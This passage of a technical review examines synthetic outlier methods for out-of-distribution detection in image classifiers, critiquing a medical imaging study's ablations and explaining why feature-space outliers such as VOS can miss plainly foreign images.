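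The recipe also did worse than other methods in some other tests. NDA++ was slightly better on knees. VOS was better at separating breast tissue from bowel tissue (95.97% AUROC against 92.47%) and at recognizing blood cells as foreign to PathMNIST (99.3% against 95.3%). But the recipe's AUROC was still above 90% in each of these tests, and it never fell below 70% on the two larger classifiers.

Narayanaswamy and colleagues count one of the bowel-tissue test sets, a separate collection of 1,350 images of colorectal adenocarcinoma, as a semantic shift. That label is doubtful because this cancer is one of the six categories the classifier was trained on. Unless the collection shows only the withheld tissues, a detector that flags these images is rejecting a known class from new patients. The recipe's AUROC of 96.11% on this collection raised its novel-class average.

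### Tissue from a new hospital

Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested the change of hospital in Camelyon-17, using a ResNet-50 and treating the breast-tissue images from the fifth centre as OOD. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| VOS | 43.44 |
| VOS++ | 79.48 |
| NDA | 28.20 |
| NDA++ | 36.46 |
| Combined recipe | 87.35 |

Feature-space outliers did better than image outliers here, by 15 points when the inliers were training images and by 43 when they were AugMix images. With NDA, the new hospital's images ranked as more familiar than the known hospitals' in about 72 of 100 pairings. Narayanaswamy and colleagues acknowledge in the talk that latent-space outliers did better than NDA's on this shift.

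However, the most successful method, the recipe, used image outliers, as NDA did. Replacing NDA's training-image inliers with feature-space inliers raised the AUROC by 59 points, far more than the difference between VOS and NDA. The paper reports that the recipe improved on the baselines by about 7% to 35%, but the figures above show improvements of 8 to 59 points.

It is also unclear whether a hospital would want this result, because the researchers don't report how accurately the classifier labels tissue from the fifth centre.

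### How much of the effect comes from the space?

The paper's ablation study, which compares versions of the method with parts swapped or removed, covers only ISIC2019. The average AUROC was 61.5% for image inliers with feature-space outliers, 77.3% for image inliers with image outliers, and 91.8% for the combined recipe. The researchers conclude from the first two figures that image outliers are consistently better than feature-space outliers.

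These figures match the averages for VOS and NDA, which use the training images as inliers. The detailed results also allow the same comparison with AugMix inliers and on bowel tissue:

| Inliers | Outliers | ISIC2019 | NCT (bowel tissue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Feature space (VOS) | 61.47 | 85.75 |
| Training images | Images (NDA) | 77.34 | 85.34 |
| AugMix images | Feature space (VOS++) | 77.12 | 74.23 |
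| AugMix images | Images (NDA++) | 77.94 | 64.73 |
| Feature space | Images (recipe) | 91.84 | 97.48 |
| Feature space | Feature space | Not tested | Not tested |

The 16-point advantage of image outliers on ISIC2019 shrinks to less than one point with AugMix inliers. On bowel tissue, the two kinds of outlier tie when the inliers are training images, and feature-space outliers lead by 9.5 points when the inliers come from AugMix. Calling image outliers "consistently better" is therefore too strong. An overall average is a poor guide to which outliers to use, because it depends on the mix of test collections. On bowel tissue, NDA was 13 points better than VOS on modality shifts and 19 points worse on novel classes, and these differences roughly cancel in the average.

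Even the difference on modality shifts doesn't isolate the effect of space, because jigsaws also differ from Gaussian tail points in content, variety and distance from the training data. One way to isolate it would be to compute the jigsaws' feature vectors and feed only those to the last layer, without updating the feature extractor. If this worked as well as ordinary NDA, the type of outlier would matter more than the space.

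Timing is another confound. Training included image outliers from the start, but VOS and VOS++ added their outliers only at epoch 40. The ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs and its learning rate halved every ten, so feature-space outliers affected only the last fifth of training, at a sixteenth of the initial learning rate. Those ten epochs account for about 3% of the sum of the learning rates over all 50 epochs. For the WideResNet, which trained for 100 epochs, the share after epoch 40 is about 6%.

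The delay made some sense, because starting VOS too early had hurt Du and colleagues' detector. But the researchers could also have delayed the image outliers, or trained longer after adding the feature-space ones. VOS may have done worse partly because the network had so little time to learn from its outliers.

The comparison also lacks a version that synthesizes both inliers and outliers in feature space. Narayanaswamy and colleagues call this infeasible because both would come from the tails of the same Gaussians. The labels would contradict each other only if the two sets overlapped, and they don't have to. Inliers could come from nearer the centre of each class, while outliers could come from well beyond the edge or from the low-variance directions that *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* uses.

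Without this version, we cannot tell whether the recipe needs image outliers or its inliers would work about as well with suitable feature-space outliers. The inliers alone are not enough, since they reached only 72.2% in the ablation.

NDA and the combined recipe are easier to compare because they share image outliers, loss and starting epoch, and differ only in their inliers. Feature-space inliers raised the average AUROC by 14.5 points on ISIC2019 and 12.1 on bowel tissue. The study's best-controlled result is therefore about inliers, although most of its discussion of modality shifts is about outliers.

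This comparison also doesn't show which space is better for inliers, because the recipe's inliers are unusual members of each class, whereas most training images are typical. Using the training images whose features lie furthest from the class mean as inliers would test whether unusual examples are enough. Sampling feature-space inliers from near the class mean would test whether inliers need to be unusual.

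### Accuracy, repeated runs and later versions

The recipe improved detection with little effect on classification accuracy. According to the 2022 version by Narayanaswamy and colleagues, balanced accuracy on the skin lesion types used in training was 81.7% for the recipe, 80.4% for VOS and 80.7% for NDA. On bowel tissue the recipe scored 99.1%, slightly below the others. It trailed VOS most on kidney tissue, by 3.5 points.

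None of the tables reports variation between repeated training runs. The 2022 version gives a standard deviation beside each modality-shift average, but it describes the spread across OOD datasets. For example, the 89.4 ± 12.9 for VOS on BloodMNIST means that some OOD datasets were much easier to detect than others.

*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) lists AUROCs for VOS on five other tests, with error margins of 0.5 to 2.1 points. These margins are only a rough guide, since a different dataset could easily be noisier. If they were similar here, VOS's one-point lead over the recipe on withheld lesions would mean very little, but the 60-point difference between VOS and VOS++ on knees would be far too large to attribute to chance.

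The versions of the study don't independently confirm its results. *Improved Medical Out-of-Distribution Detectors For Modality and Semantic Shifts* (Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues) covers only MedMNIST. The 2022 version added the two larger datasets, and most of its figures reappear unchanged in *Know Your Space*, which the team presented at the Medical Imaging with Deep Learning conference in July 2023. The supplement to *Exploring Inlier and Outlier Specification for Improved Medical OOD Detection*, from October 2023, repeats the ablation figures and the reason for leaving out the version with feature-space inliers and outliers.

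Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where several of the researchers worked, announced the code's public release in July 2023 (*New Repo*, 2023). Another group could use the code to repeat the experiments with several random seeds, matched starting epochs and the missing combination, but no such replication seems to have appeared.

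## Why can a detector trained on feature-space outliers miss plainly foreign images?

With VOS, the skin-lesion classifier usually scored knee X-rays as more familiar than real skin lesions, giving an AUROC of 23%. But the AUROC rose to 83% when AugMix inliers were added to the same kind of outliers, and a VOS classifier of bowel tissue reached 95% on knees. VOS also did much better on the withheld lesions than on knees, although the lesions look far more like the training data. Such misses have several plausible explanations, and more than one may be true.

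### The outlier loss doesn't reach the feature extractor

A VOS outlier enters the network just before the last layer. Du and colleagues compute its logits as f(v) = Wᵀv, where W holds the last layer's weights. If the outlier loss trains only that layer, it doesn't train the feature extractor where to map foreign images, such as an image of a knee.

The formula alone doesn't settle whether the loss on a synthetic outlier v reaches the feature extractor. VOS draws v from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance come from real feature vectors, which depend on the extractor's weights. Software can carry gradients back through a random draw, so the loss could in principle change those weights.

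The outlier loss does not update the feature extractor. *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*, from a library of OOD detection methods, reuses parts of Du and colleagues' training script. It detaches each feature vector before storing it, so no gradient can flow back through it. The loss therefore updates the last layer, the class weights in the energy formula and the small network φ. In the skin-lesion classifier, the last layer has 10,245 weights and constants, while the extractor has about 23.5 million.

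The inlier half of the loss trains the extractor, because pytorch-ood computes inlier energies from the ordinary logits of training images. The energy loss in VOS therefore trains the extractor to lower the energy of real images, but never to raise the energy of any image. This may lower the energy of knee images along with that of lesion images.

The combined recipe does the reverse, using sampled vectors as inliers and images as outliers. So if Narayanaswamy and colleagues' code also detaches stored features, the energy loss only pushes the extractor to raise the energy of damaged images. NDA uses images for both, so its loss also pushes the extractor to lower the energy of inlier images. Average AUROC on modality shifts rises in the same order, from VOS to NDA to the combined recipe.

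The order does not hold on tissue from a new hospital, where VOS beat NDA by 15 points. VOS++ is a bigger problem for this explanation, because its outlier loss has the same limited reach as VOS's, yet VOS++ detects knee images far better. Limited reach alone therefore can't cause the miss.

Training only the last layer on the features of jigsaw images would test this explanation. If knee images were then as easy to detect as with ordinary NDA, how far the gradient reaches would not matter. The code confirms the premise, but no one seems to have run this experiment yet.

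### Outliers around a class can't fence it in

Du and colleagues choose their density threshold so that outliers lie "near class boundary". The features of a knee image may lie elsewhere, where the loss has no examples. The method also has a problem close to the boundary.

If the features are Gaussian, as VOS assumes, and have 2,048 dimensions, a VOS outlier is only about 6% further from the class mean than an ordinary feature vector, and it lies in a random direction. The last layer reduces each outlier to five logits. Across outliers, these logits have the same average as those of real images from that class, and their spread is only about 6% wider. No function of the logits can separate two such similar groups well, whatever weights the last layer has, so training that layer can't make the outlier loss low.

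A linear last layer also can't surround a class with high energy. The negative energy is a convex function of the features, which means that the energy halfway between two points is at least the average of the energies at those points. For a class mean μ and any step d,

E(μ) ≥ ½ E(μ + d) + ½ E(μ − d)

Suppose the class mean μ has an energy of −20 and training has raised the energy of an outlier at μ + d to −7. The point μ − d, equally far from the mean on the other side, must then have an energy of −33 or lower. The detector will accept that point and rate it as more in-distribution than the class mean.

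For the same reason, the feature vectors that the detector rejects always form a convex region. The last layer can therefore place a rejected region between the classes, but not a rejected ring around one of them. So midpoints between classes, where HamOS starts its chains, are a more promising place for outliers than the outer edge of a class.

VOS does help in some tests. With PASCAL-VOC as training data and MS-COCO as OOD data, Du and colleagues report an AUROC five points higher for VOS than for the plain energy score, which reaches 83.69%. The gain may come from the inlier loss, which changes the extractor, or from real features not being Gaussian. Neither explanation gives much reason to expect VOS to flag an image of a knee.

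Sampling outliers at several distances from the class means, including points near the origin, would show whether their position matters. The closest published evidence concerns image outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier of keyboards and porcupines with an extra outlier class trained on pictures of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class caught bottles and cans but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Evidently, even image outliers have to resemble the inputs they are meant to catch.

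### The features may not distinguish foreign images

A classifier can separate moles from melanomas without representing how skin differs from bone. If its feature extractor discards that information, images of a knee and a mole can end up with nearly the same feature vector. This is called feature collapse. When it happens, no threshold on the energy, or on any other function of the features, can separate the two images.

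*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* demonstrates this with a small network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

To measure the overlap in larger networks, the same paper trains a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images. A real detector couldn't do this, because it has no foreign images to learn from. The paper counts whatever this classifier misses as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of classes that ImageNet lacks, the error was over 5% even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, though, since a nonlinear detector might do better, and Mahalanobis distance, for example, is nonlinear in the features.

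Overlap was only part of the problem. Keeping just the feature directions that best suited each OOD collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. The features contained useful information, but irrelevant directions obscured it. No single selection worked for every collection. The 32 directions that helped on ImageNet-OOD worsened detection on textures and on iNaturalist's plant photographs.

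Another of the paper's examples is doubtful. The paper reports that logit-based scores fail to separate the "striped" class of the Textures collection from ImageNet. But Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that this class often shows zebras, which are an ImageNet class, so a detector is right to accept those images.

The evidence is mostly against collapse as the reason detectors miss plainly foreign images. In the brain-scan benchmark, distance in feature space separated T2 scans perfectly, while energy ranked them as familiar. A chest X-ray classifier's features also separated other body parts well. However, neither network had trained with VOS. Collapse in the skin example could be tested by training a linear classifier to distinguish knees from lesions using the VOS network's features. An AUROC near 100% would rule it out.

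The last layer can also discard information that the features contain. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, point out that a linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs ignores some directions in feature space. With 2,048 features and five logits, it ignores at least 2,043 independent directions. If a knee image's features differ from a lesion image's only along these directions, the two images have exactly the same energy, however far apart their features are. Differences along directions with very small weights barely change the energy.

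The proposed remedies are an extra linear layer, which shortens the feature vector before the logits, and a penalty on directions with small weights. FPR95 fell from 33.66% to 28.22% on CIFAR-10, and from 39.33% to 36.50% on ImageNet-100 with Dream-OOD.

A smaller blind spot may not explain these gains. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so at least 2,043 directions of the original feature vector would still have no effect. But the extra layer does change the space in which VOS samples its outliers. Dream-OOD also benefited, even though it trains on images, so the problem the remedies fix isn't limited to feature-space outliers.

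### Energy can fall without limit along a ray

Hein and colleagues' theorem about ReLU networks suggests another way for a distant input to look familiar. Their proof follows a ray from the origin through an input x. The finitely many regions in which the network is linear are convex, so a ray can't leave one and come back, and it must eventually stay in one forever. From then on, multiplying x by α gives the logits

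f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are fixed for that region. The class with the largest slope v_k · x pulls away from the others as α grows, and its probability approaches 100%.

The theorem is about the softmax, and energy behaves differently. If the largest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit. If the largest slope is negative, the energy rises without limit, so the energy score flags the input even though its softmax confidence is close to 1.

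A network with two inputs and three ReLU units can do both. Let

h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂)

and let the logits for classes A and B be

f_A = 2h₁ − h₂ − h₃

f_B = 2h₂ − h₁ − 2h₃

If the training images of class A lie around (4, 1), the network gives these results:

| Input | f_A | f_B | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), familiar | 7 | −2 | 99.99% | −7 |
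| (40, 10) | 70 | −20 | 100% | −70 |
| (−4, −1) | −5 | −10 | 99.3% | 5 |
| (−40, −10) | −50 | −100 | 100% | 50 |

The softmax gives high confidence to all four inputs. The energy score correctly ranks the last two as unfamiliar, but it ranks (40, 10) as far more familiar than the training data.

Pixel values are bounded, so a knee X-ray can't lie arbitrarily far from the origin in pixel space. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which put the inputs far outside the valid pixel range. For a house-number classifier, the median was 28.1.

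They then clipped the scaled images back to valid pixel values, and each classifier still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. But clipping takes an image off the ray. At a factor of 8.1, it also sets about 88% of the pixel values to their maximum, leaving a nearly white image with scattered specks. The experiment shows that these networks are overconfident on some valid images, but not that distance along a ray is the reason.

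The argument applies better inside the network, because the last layer is linear everywhere. Doubling a feature vector doubles the part of each logit that depends on the image. If knee images produced unusually long feature vectors that pointed roughly towards a known class, their energy would be very low. Those lengths would be easy to measure.

### Foreign images often have short feature vectors

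Most published measurements suggest that foreign images have short feature vectors. *T2FNorm* (2023) explains that a ReLU unit becomes active when it detects a feature of the training data, so an image without those features leaves many units inactive. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also reports that unseen images usually have shorter vectors, but notes that unrecognizable images can still activate a network strongly.

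Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, traced the effect through the layers by rotating handwritten digits and adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The more they distorted an image, the smaller its signal became in the later layers. Trained weights respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of distorted images aligned less with those directions, so each layer passed on less of the signal.

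The output then depended mostly on the network's constants. It approached the best prediction possible without using the image, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training data. Kang and colleagues found this trend across eight datasets and three loss functions. Exceptions included adversarial images, which are altered on purpose to fool the network.

A foreign image can have low energy even if all its features are zero, because its energy then depends only on the last layer's constants b_k. If these constants are also zero, a five-class network has an energy of −1.6, well above the inlier target of −20. But the class frequencies determine only the differences between the constants, so the inlier loss can raise them all together. If it has raised every b_k by 12, the energy is −13.6, which is much closer to the inlier target, and the class probabilities are unchanged.

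Foreign images may also end up close together in feature space. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report that the features of these images concentrate around one point, and they use the distance from that point as a detection score. If the energy at that point were low, an energy detector could miss many kinds of foreign image at once.

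However, Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, dispute that foreign images generally have shorter feature vectors. They say the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. Vector length therefore has to be measured for each network, but the skin-lesion study doesn't report it.

### The Gaussian model may fit badly

VOS and the Mahalanobis detector both model feature space with one Gaussian per class and a shared covariance. Müller and Hein tested the assumptions of this model on several ImageNet networks. Under this model, the high-dimensional feature vectors of one class should all have about the same length. In a SwinV2 transformer, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, and the features had much heavier tails than a Gaussian.

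The classes didn't share a covariance either. In a typical direction, the variance of a SwinV2 class differed from the shared variance by about half. For a vision transformer trained with a different recipe, augreg, the difference was about a fifth. The Mahalanobis detector also worked better on that network, with an FPR95 of 31.3% on NINCO, compared with 58.2% for SwinV2.

Rescaling every feature vector to length 1 made SwinV2's features more Gaussian and also lowered its FPR95 on NINCO to 31.3%. Across 44 networks and five OOD collections, the same rescaling cut average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%.

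A better fit doesn't always improve detection, though. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* fits the same Gaussian model to a ResNet-50's features, then gradually replaces its covariance with one that has equal variance in all directions. As the fit worsens, detection steadily improves. Both papers use the Gaussian model as a detector, so neither shows what happens when a network trains on outliers sampled from it.

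A poor Gaussian fit could put VOS outliers in useless regions of feature space for reasons other than heavy tails. A ResNet-50's features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they can never be negative, but a Gaussian will often produce negative values for features that are usually close to zero. Many VOS outliers may therefore be vectors that no image could produce, and learning to reject them won't necessarily help the detector reject an image of a knee.

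A bad fit could make VOS work poorly in general, but it doesn't explain why knees were harder to detect than withheld lesions. A perfect fit wouldn't solve the problem either, because the outliers' logits would then be almost the same as those of real images. A fair test would replace only the sampling step, for example with the one from NPOS or *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, and keep the loss and schedule the same.

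### Black, white and grey images

Some of the most direct evidence comes from 17 "unit tests" that Bitterwolf and colleagues released alongside NINCO, a hand-checked collection of photographs. Each test has 400 synthetic images of one kind, such as plain black or noise, that any detector should reject. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

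Many detectors failed. These are the percentages of images that three networks accepted, using Mahalanobis distance:

| Network | Black | White | Grey | Single colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained on a larger dataset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on a larger dataset | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Detection using the largest softmax probability rejected all of these images on all three networks, so the logits contained enough information to reject them even where the Gaussian model accepted every one.

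Müller and Hein attribute the failures to vector length. Plain images activate the network weakly, so their feature vectors are short and can lie close to the class means. For example, if a class has 2,048 features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 20 units from the origin, ordinary members are about 45 units from the mean, but a vector of zeros is only 20 units away. Three networks had 5, 10 and 14 failed tests out of 17, and rescaling the feature vectors to length 1 reduced all three counts to zero.

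This suggests a gap in VOS. In the example, its outliers would be about 48 units from the class mean, just beyond the ordinary members. A foreign image at 20 units would be inside the shell formed by those members, where there are no training images or outliers. Making the outliers more extreme would move them even further from the foreign image.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested post-hoc scores on classifiers that had already been trained, so whether VOS classifiers fail in this way is unknown. Judging by the softmax results, short vectors might still get high energy. The unit tests would be easy to add to any study of synthetic outliers.

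### What image outliers change

A jigsaw passes through the whole network, so its loss trains the extractor as well as the last layer. This encourages the extractor to keep information that classification doesn't need, such as whether an image is intact. Training can also move the outliers to a part of feature space that a linear last layer can reject. Shah's apple-leaf experiment supports this, since fine-tuning on outlier images made flowers much easier to separate from leaves by distance in feature space.

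Hein and colleagues provide an earlier example. They trained classifiers to be unsure about noise images, which they made by scrambling the pixels of training images or drawing random values, then blurring the result. A second version searched near each noise image for the small change that most increased the classifier's confidence, and trained on that instead. These are the AUROCs in percent for CIFAR-10 classifiers, using softmax confidence as the score:

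| OOD images | Ordinary training | Noise images | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |

Training on noise helped the network detect house numbers, although it never trained on them as outliers. The noise did not help it detect CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much like those in CIFAR-10. Noise has no recognizable objects, so a network can learn to reject it without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

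Jigsaws have the same limitation with unseen diseases. A withheld lesion has an intact outline, natural colours and no straight seams, so a network could reject every jigsaw and random convolution without learning any feature that distinguishes that lesion from a melanoma. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* describes a similar difficulty when a classifier of landbirds and waterbirds is shown a hen, which shares many high-level features with both.

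The last row of the table shows that a detector trained on image outliers can miss outliers even close to its training examples. The classifier that rejected all ordinary noise almost always scored slightly altered noise as more in-distribution than real photographs.

Using real photographs as training outliers can leave gaps too. When *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* did this for a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved on most datasets of unseen classes but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. The training also lowered accuracy on distorted images of known classes by over 10%. A hospital that wants its classifier to cope with a new scanner would have to check for this loss of accuracy.

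NDA's worst result on a medical modality shift may be another such gap. Its kidney tissue classifier had an AUROC of 13.7% on cross-sections of the retina, so it usually ranked the retina as more familiar than kidney tissue. If the classifier had learned to recognize outliers by their seams and scrambled texture, the retina's smooth, continuous layers might look more intact than real kidney tissue.

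Unnatural colour could be another cue, since random convolutions can turn a grey image into a coloured one and both of these datasets are grey. Colour can't be the whole explanation, though, because NDA's classifier of grey CT scans also tended to accept brightly coloured blood cells. The outliers can't be the whole explanation either, because the combined recipe used the same kinds of damaged images with feature-space inliers, and its AUROC on the retinal scans was 77.6%.

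## Does the finding hold outside medical imaging?

The finding holds only partly on everyday photographs. Image outliers sometimes do better than feature-space outliers and sometimes worse, depending on the quality of the images and what the detector has to detect. Much of the evidence comes from the papers that introduced VOS, NPOS and Dream-OOD, which share several researchers. In each paper, the new method ranks first, so the individual tests are more informative than the overall rankings.

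### A win for feature space

In the VOS paper, Du and colleagues trained object detectors on PASCAL-VOC with different kinds of outliers and tested them on MS-COCO:

| Outliers | What enters the network | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain energy score) | – | 83.69 |
| GAN pictures | Image | 83.67 |
| Mixup, two settings | Image | 61.23 and 63.99 |
| Training features plus learned noise | Feature vector | 66.67 |
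| Background regions, three selections | Feature vector | 63.45 to 77.26 |
| Gaussian noise | Feature vector | 85.98 |
| VOS | Feature vector | 88.70 |

GAN images made no difference to AUROC, and mixup lowered it by about 20 points. Mixup also reduced mean average precision, a measure of how well the detector finds and labels familiar objects, from 48.7 to as low as 44.3. A blend of a dog and a sheep still looks like both animals, so training the network to give the blend low confidence probably also lowers its confidence on dogs.

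These outliers differed in more than the space they were made in. Du and colleagues say they trained the network to give uniform probabilities on GAN and mixup images, whereas VOS trains it to give high energy on its outliers. Elsewhere they say every variant used the same loss, so it isn't clear how closely the conditions matched.

The choice of outlier within feature space also mattered more than the choice of space. The best and worst feature-space outliers were 25 points apart, while VOS beat the GAN-generated images by five. Du and colleagues think background regions did badly because their features are too close to those of the training objects.

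Results from classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs suggest that the GAN itself was part of the problem. GAN outliers gave an average AUROC of 89.60% on a WideResNet but 54.14% on a DenseNet, another convolutional design. VOS reached 94.06% and 95.33% on the same two networks. Energy without synthetic outliers reached 91.88% and 94.51%, so VOS added less than one percentage point on the DenseNet.

### Better pictures

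The VOS paper argues that feature space is easier to work in than pixel space. A year later, in the Dream-OOD paper, Du and colleagues argued that images contain variety and fine detail that VOS and NPOS outliers lack. They trained a ResNet-34 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it on plants (iNaturalist), two collections of scenes (Places and SUN) and textures. These are the AUROCs in percent:

| Method | Plants | Places | SUN | Textures | Average |
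|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 94.82 | 90.76 | 91.71 | 80.54 | 89.46 |
| ReAct, no outliers | 96.05 | 92.28 | 93.04 | 85.19 | 91.64 |
| GAN pictures | 71.35 | 69.85 | 67.56 | 59.16 | 66.98 |
| VOS | 93.77 | 91.77 | 93.17 | 81.42 | 90.03 |
| NPOS | 86.52 | 83.50 | 87.99 | 98.13 | 89.04 |
| Dream-OOD | 96.10 | 93.11 | 93.31 | 85.56 | 92.02 |

The highest and lowest averages both belong to methods that train on images. Feature space looks far better than image space when VOS is compared only with the GAN, but slightly worse when it is compared only with Dream-OOD.

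The choice of pictures affects detection even when the generator stays the same. Du and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to make equally large sets of outliers in four simpler ways. The average AUROC was 87.84% for pictures of the 900 other ImageNet classes, 89.91% for class names with random noise, 90.82% for mixtures of two class names and 91.45% for class names with learned noise. VOS falls in the middle of that range, and the pictures of other classes did worse than training without outliers.

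The advantage of synthetic images was larger on CIFAR-100. Dream-OOD had an average AUROC of 90.15%, compared with 85.90% for NPOS, 79.48% for VOS and 77.07% for plain energy. The four simpler kinds of diffusion image scored between 85.87% and 88.83%, so even the worst roughly equalled NPOS. Training on 300,000 real photographs gave a slightly higher AUROC (91.34%) than Dream-OOD but a worse FPR95 (54.32%, compared with 40.31%).

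On ImageNet-100, however, the benefit of synthesizing outliers at all was small. Dream-OOD beat ReAct, a post-hoc method, by 0.4 points, which is the same as the standard deviation Du and colleagues report for Dream-OOD over three runs.

### Textures reverse the medical pattern

The medical finding did not carry over to texture photographs. These count as far-OOD for an object classifier because a close-up of woven cloth or cracked paint shows no object, so image outliers would have been expected to do better on them. Dream-OOD, which uses image outliers, reached only 85.56% on textures, while NPOS reached 98.13%. On plants and scenes, Dream-OOD was 5 to 10 points ahead of NPOS. Without textures, the averages would be 94.2% for Dream-OOD, 92.9% for VOS and 86.0% for NPOS.

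CIFAR-100 shows a similar split. NPOS was better on house numbers (97.84% against 87.01%) and textures, while Dream-OOD was better on all three scene datasets. Stable Diffusion usually produces pictures of things and places, which may be why its outliers helped more with scenes than with textures or house numbers.

NPOS's success on textures may have little to do with its outliers. ViM, a post-hoc method that doesn't train on outliers, scored 96.63% on textures and between 81% and 87% on the other three collections. NPOS's scores follow almost the same pattern, and its tight class clusters alone could make textures easier to detect.

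NPOS and Dream-OOD use the same sampling procedure, so comparing them comes close to testing where an outlier should enter the network. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the entry point, because the two methods sample from different feature spaces, train the classifier with different losses and compute different detection scores. NPOS's classification accuracy was also two points lower.

### Three methods in the same code

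Researchers can remove some of these differences by running the methods in a shared codebase. Gao and colleagues built their experiments on the code of OpenOOD, the benchmark described earlier, and gave every method a ResNet-18 with 224-pixel images. They scored the outlier-trained networks with energy. Averaging their results over the benchmark's near- and far-OOD collections gives these AUROCs in percent:

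| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 92.45 | 94.29 | 80.47 | 81.04 |
| VOS | 92.35 | 94.53 | 79.15 | 78.38 |
| NPOS | 54.82 | 63.86 | 50.18 | 53.20 |
| Outlier Aware Learning | 92.99 | 96.28 | 82.03 | 84.04 |

VOS made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it lowered AUROC by 1.3 points on near-OOD data and 2.7 points on far-OOD data. The largest drop was five points, on textures. The CIFAR-100 result points in the same direction as the medical one, but the effect is tiny compared with VOS's failure on knee X-rays.

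NPOS was close to chance on CIFAR-100 in Gao and colleagues' tests, whereas Tao and colleagues, who developed it, measured 89.12% on CIFAR-100 and 95.22% on CIFAR-10. The test collections differ, but not enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points. A more likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues used an energy score, while NPOS is designed for a softmax score. They also list no classification accuracy for NPOS, perhaps because it has no ordinary last layer to produce one. If so, these figures are weak evidence about NPOS's outliers.

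Outlier Aware Learning, Gao and colleagues' method, uses diffusion latents instead of finished pictures. With only 300 latents, it averaged 83.36% over all six CIFAR-100 test collections, compared with 80.85% for plain energy and 78.64% for VOS.

The ablation study suggests another cause, the method's use of knowledge distillation, which trains the small network to imitate a large pretrained transformer. AUROC was 83.50% with distillation alone, slightly higher than the full method's average, and 80.12% with the outliers alone, slightly lower than plain energy. On a ResNet-50, the full method also raised classification accuracy from 75.16% to 86.37%, which is much easier to attribute to distillation than to outliers.

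Gao and colleagues also report beating Dream-OOD on CIFAR-100, but they took Dream-OOD's figures from its own paper, which used a different network. The two papers disagree even about plain energy, as these AUROCs in percent show:

| Test images | Energy, Dream-OOD paper | Dream-OOD | Energy, Gao and colleagues | Outlier Aware Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 70.90 | 87.01 | 87.53 | 86.13 |
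| Textures | 78.87 | 88.82 | 68.86 | 75.57 |
| Places365 scenes | 76.00 | 79.94 | 86.39 | 87.62 |

Outlier Aware Learning is ahead of Dream-OOD only on scenes, where its network already had a ten-point advantage before any training on outliers. Dream-OOD improved more over its own starting point on all three collections.

### Unseen breeds and damaged parts

Most of these tests use far-OOD data. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* compares the two spaces on harder cases, including unseen dog breeds and defective industrial parts. Dream-OOD had an AUROC of 79.00% on the dogs, 20 points lower than VOS, but 94.69% on the defective parts, 14 points higher. Over the paper's four tasks, Dream-OOD averaged 85.76% and VOS averaged 86.21%.

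NCIS, a successor to Dream-OOD, also generates outlier images with a diffusion model, but it chooses them using a more flexible model of the training features. It reached 99.35% on the dogs and 96.50% on the parts. GCOS, the paper's own feature-space method, scored within one percentage point of NCIS on both tasks, so better ways of choosing outliers worked well in both image space and feature space.

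Some of the other baselines in that comparison look odd. On the dogs, plain energy has an AUROC of 88.35% and the largest logit has 58.42%. With ten classes, the two scores for any image can differ by at most 2.3, so such a large gap in AUROC is surprising if both came from the same network and test set. The VOS and Dream-OOD figures may still be comparable, but another group should repeat the test before anyone relies on it.

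### When the features come from a large pretrained model

Feature-space outliers depend on the features, and many current systems take these from a large pretrained model. Tao and colleagues tested NPOS both on a ResNet-101 trained from scratch and on CLIP, where they fine-tuned only the last two blocks of the image encoder. VOS+ uses the same classification loss as NPOS but samples its outliers from Gaussians, as VOS does. These are average AUROCs in percent:

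| Method | ResNet-101, 100 classes | CLIP, 100 classes | CLIP, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, no outliers | 84.31 | 94.99 | 88.90 |
| KNN, no outliers | 88.07 | 95.16 | 90.97 |
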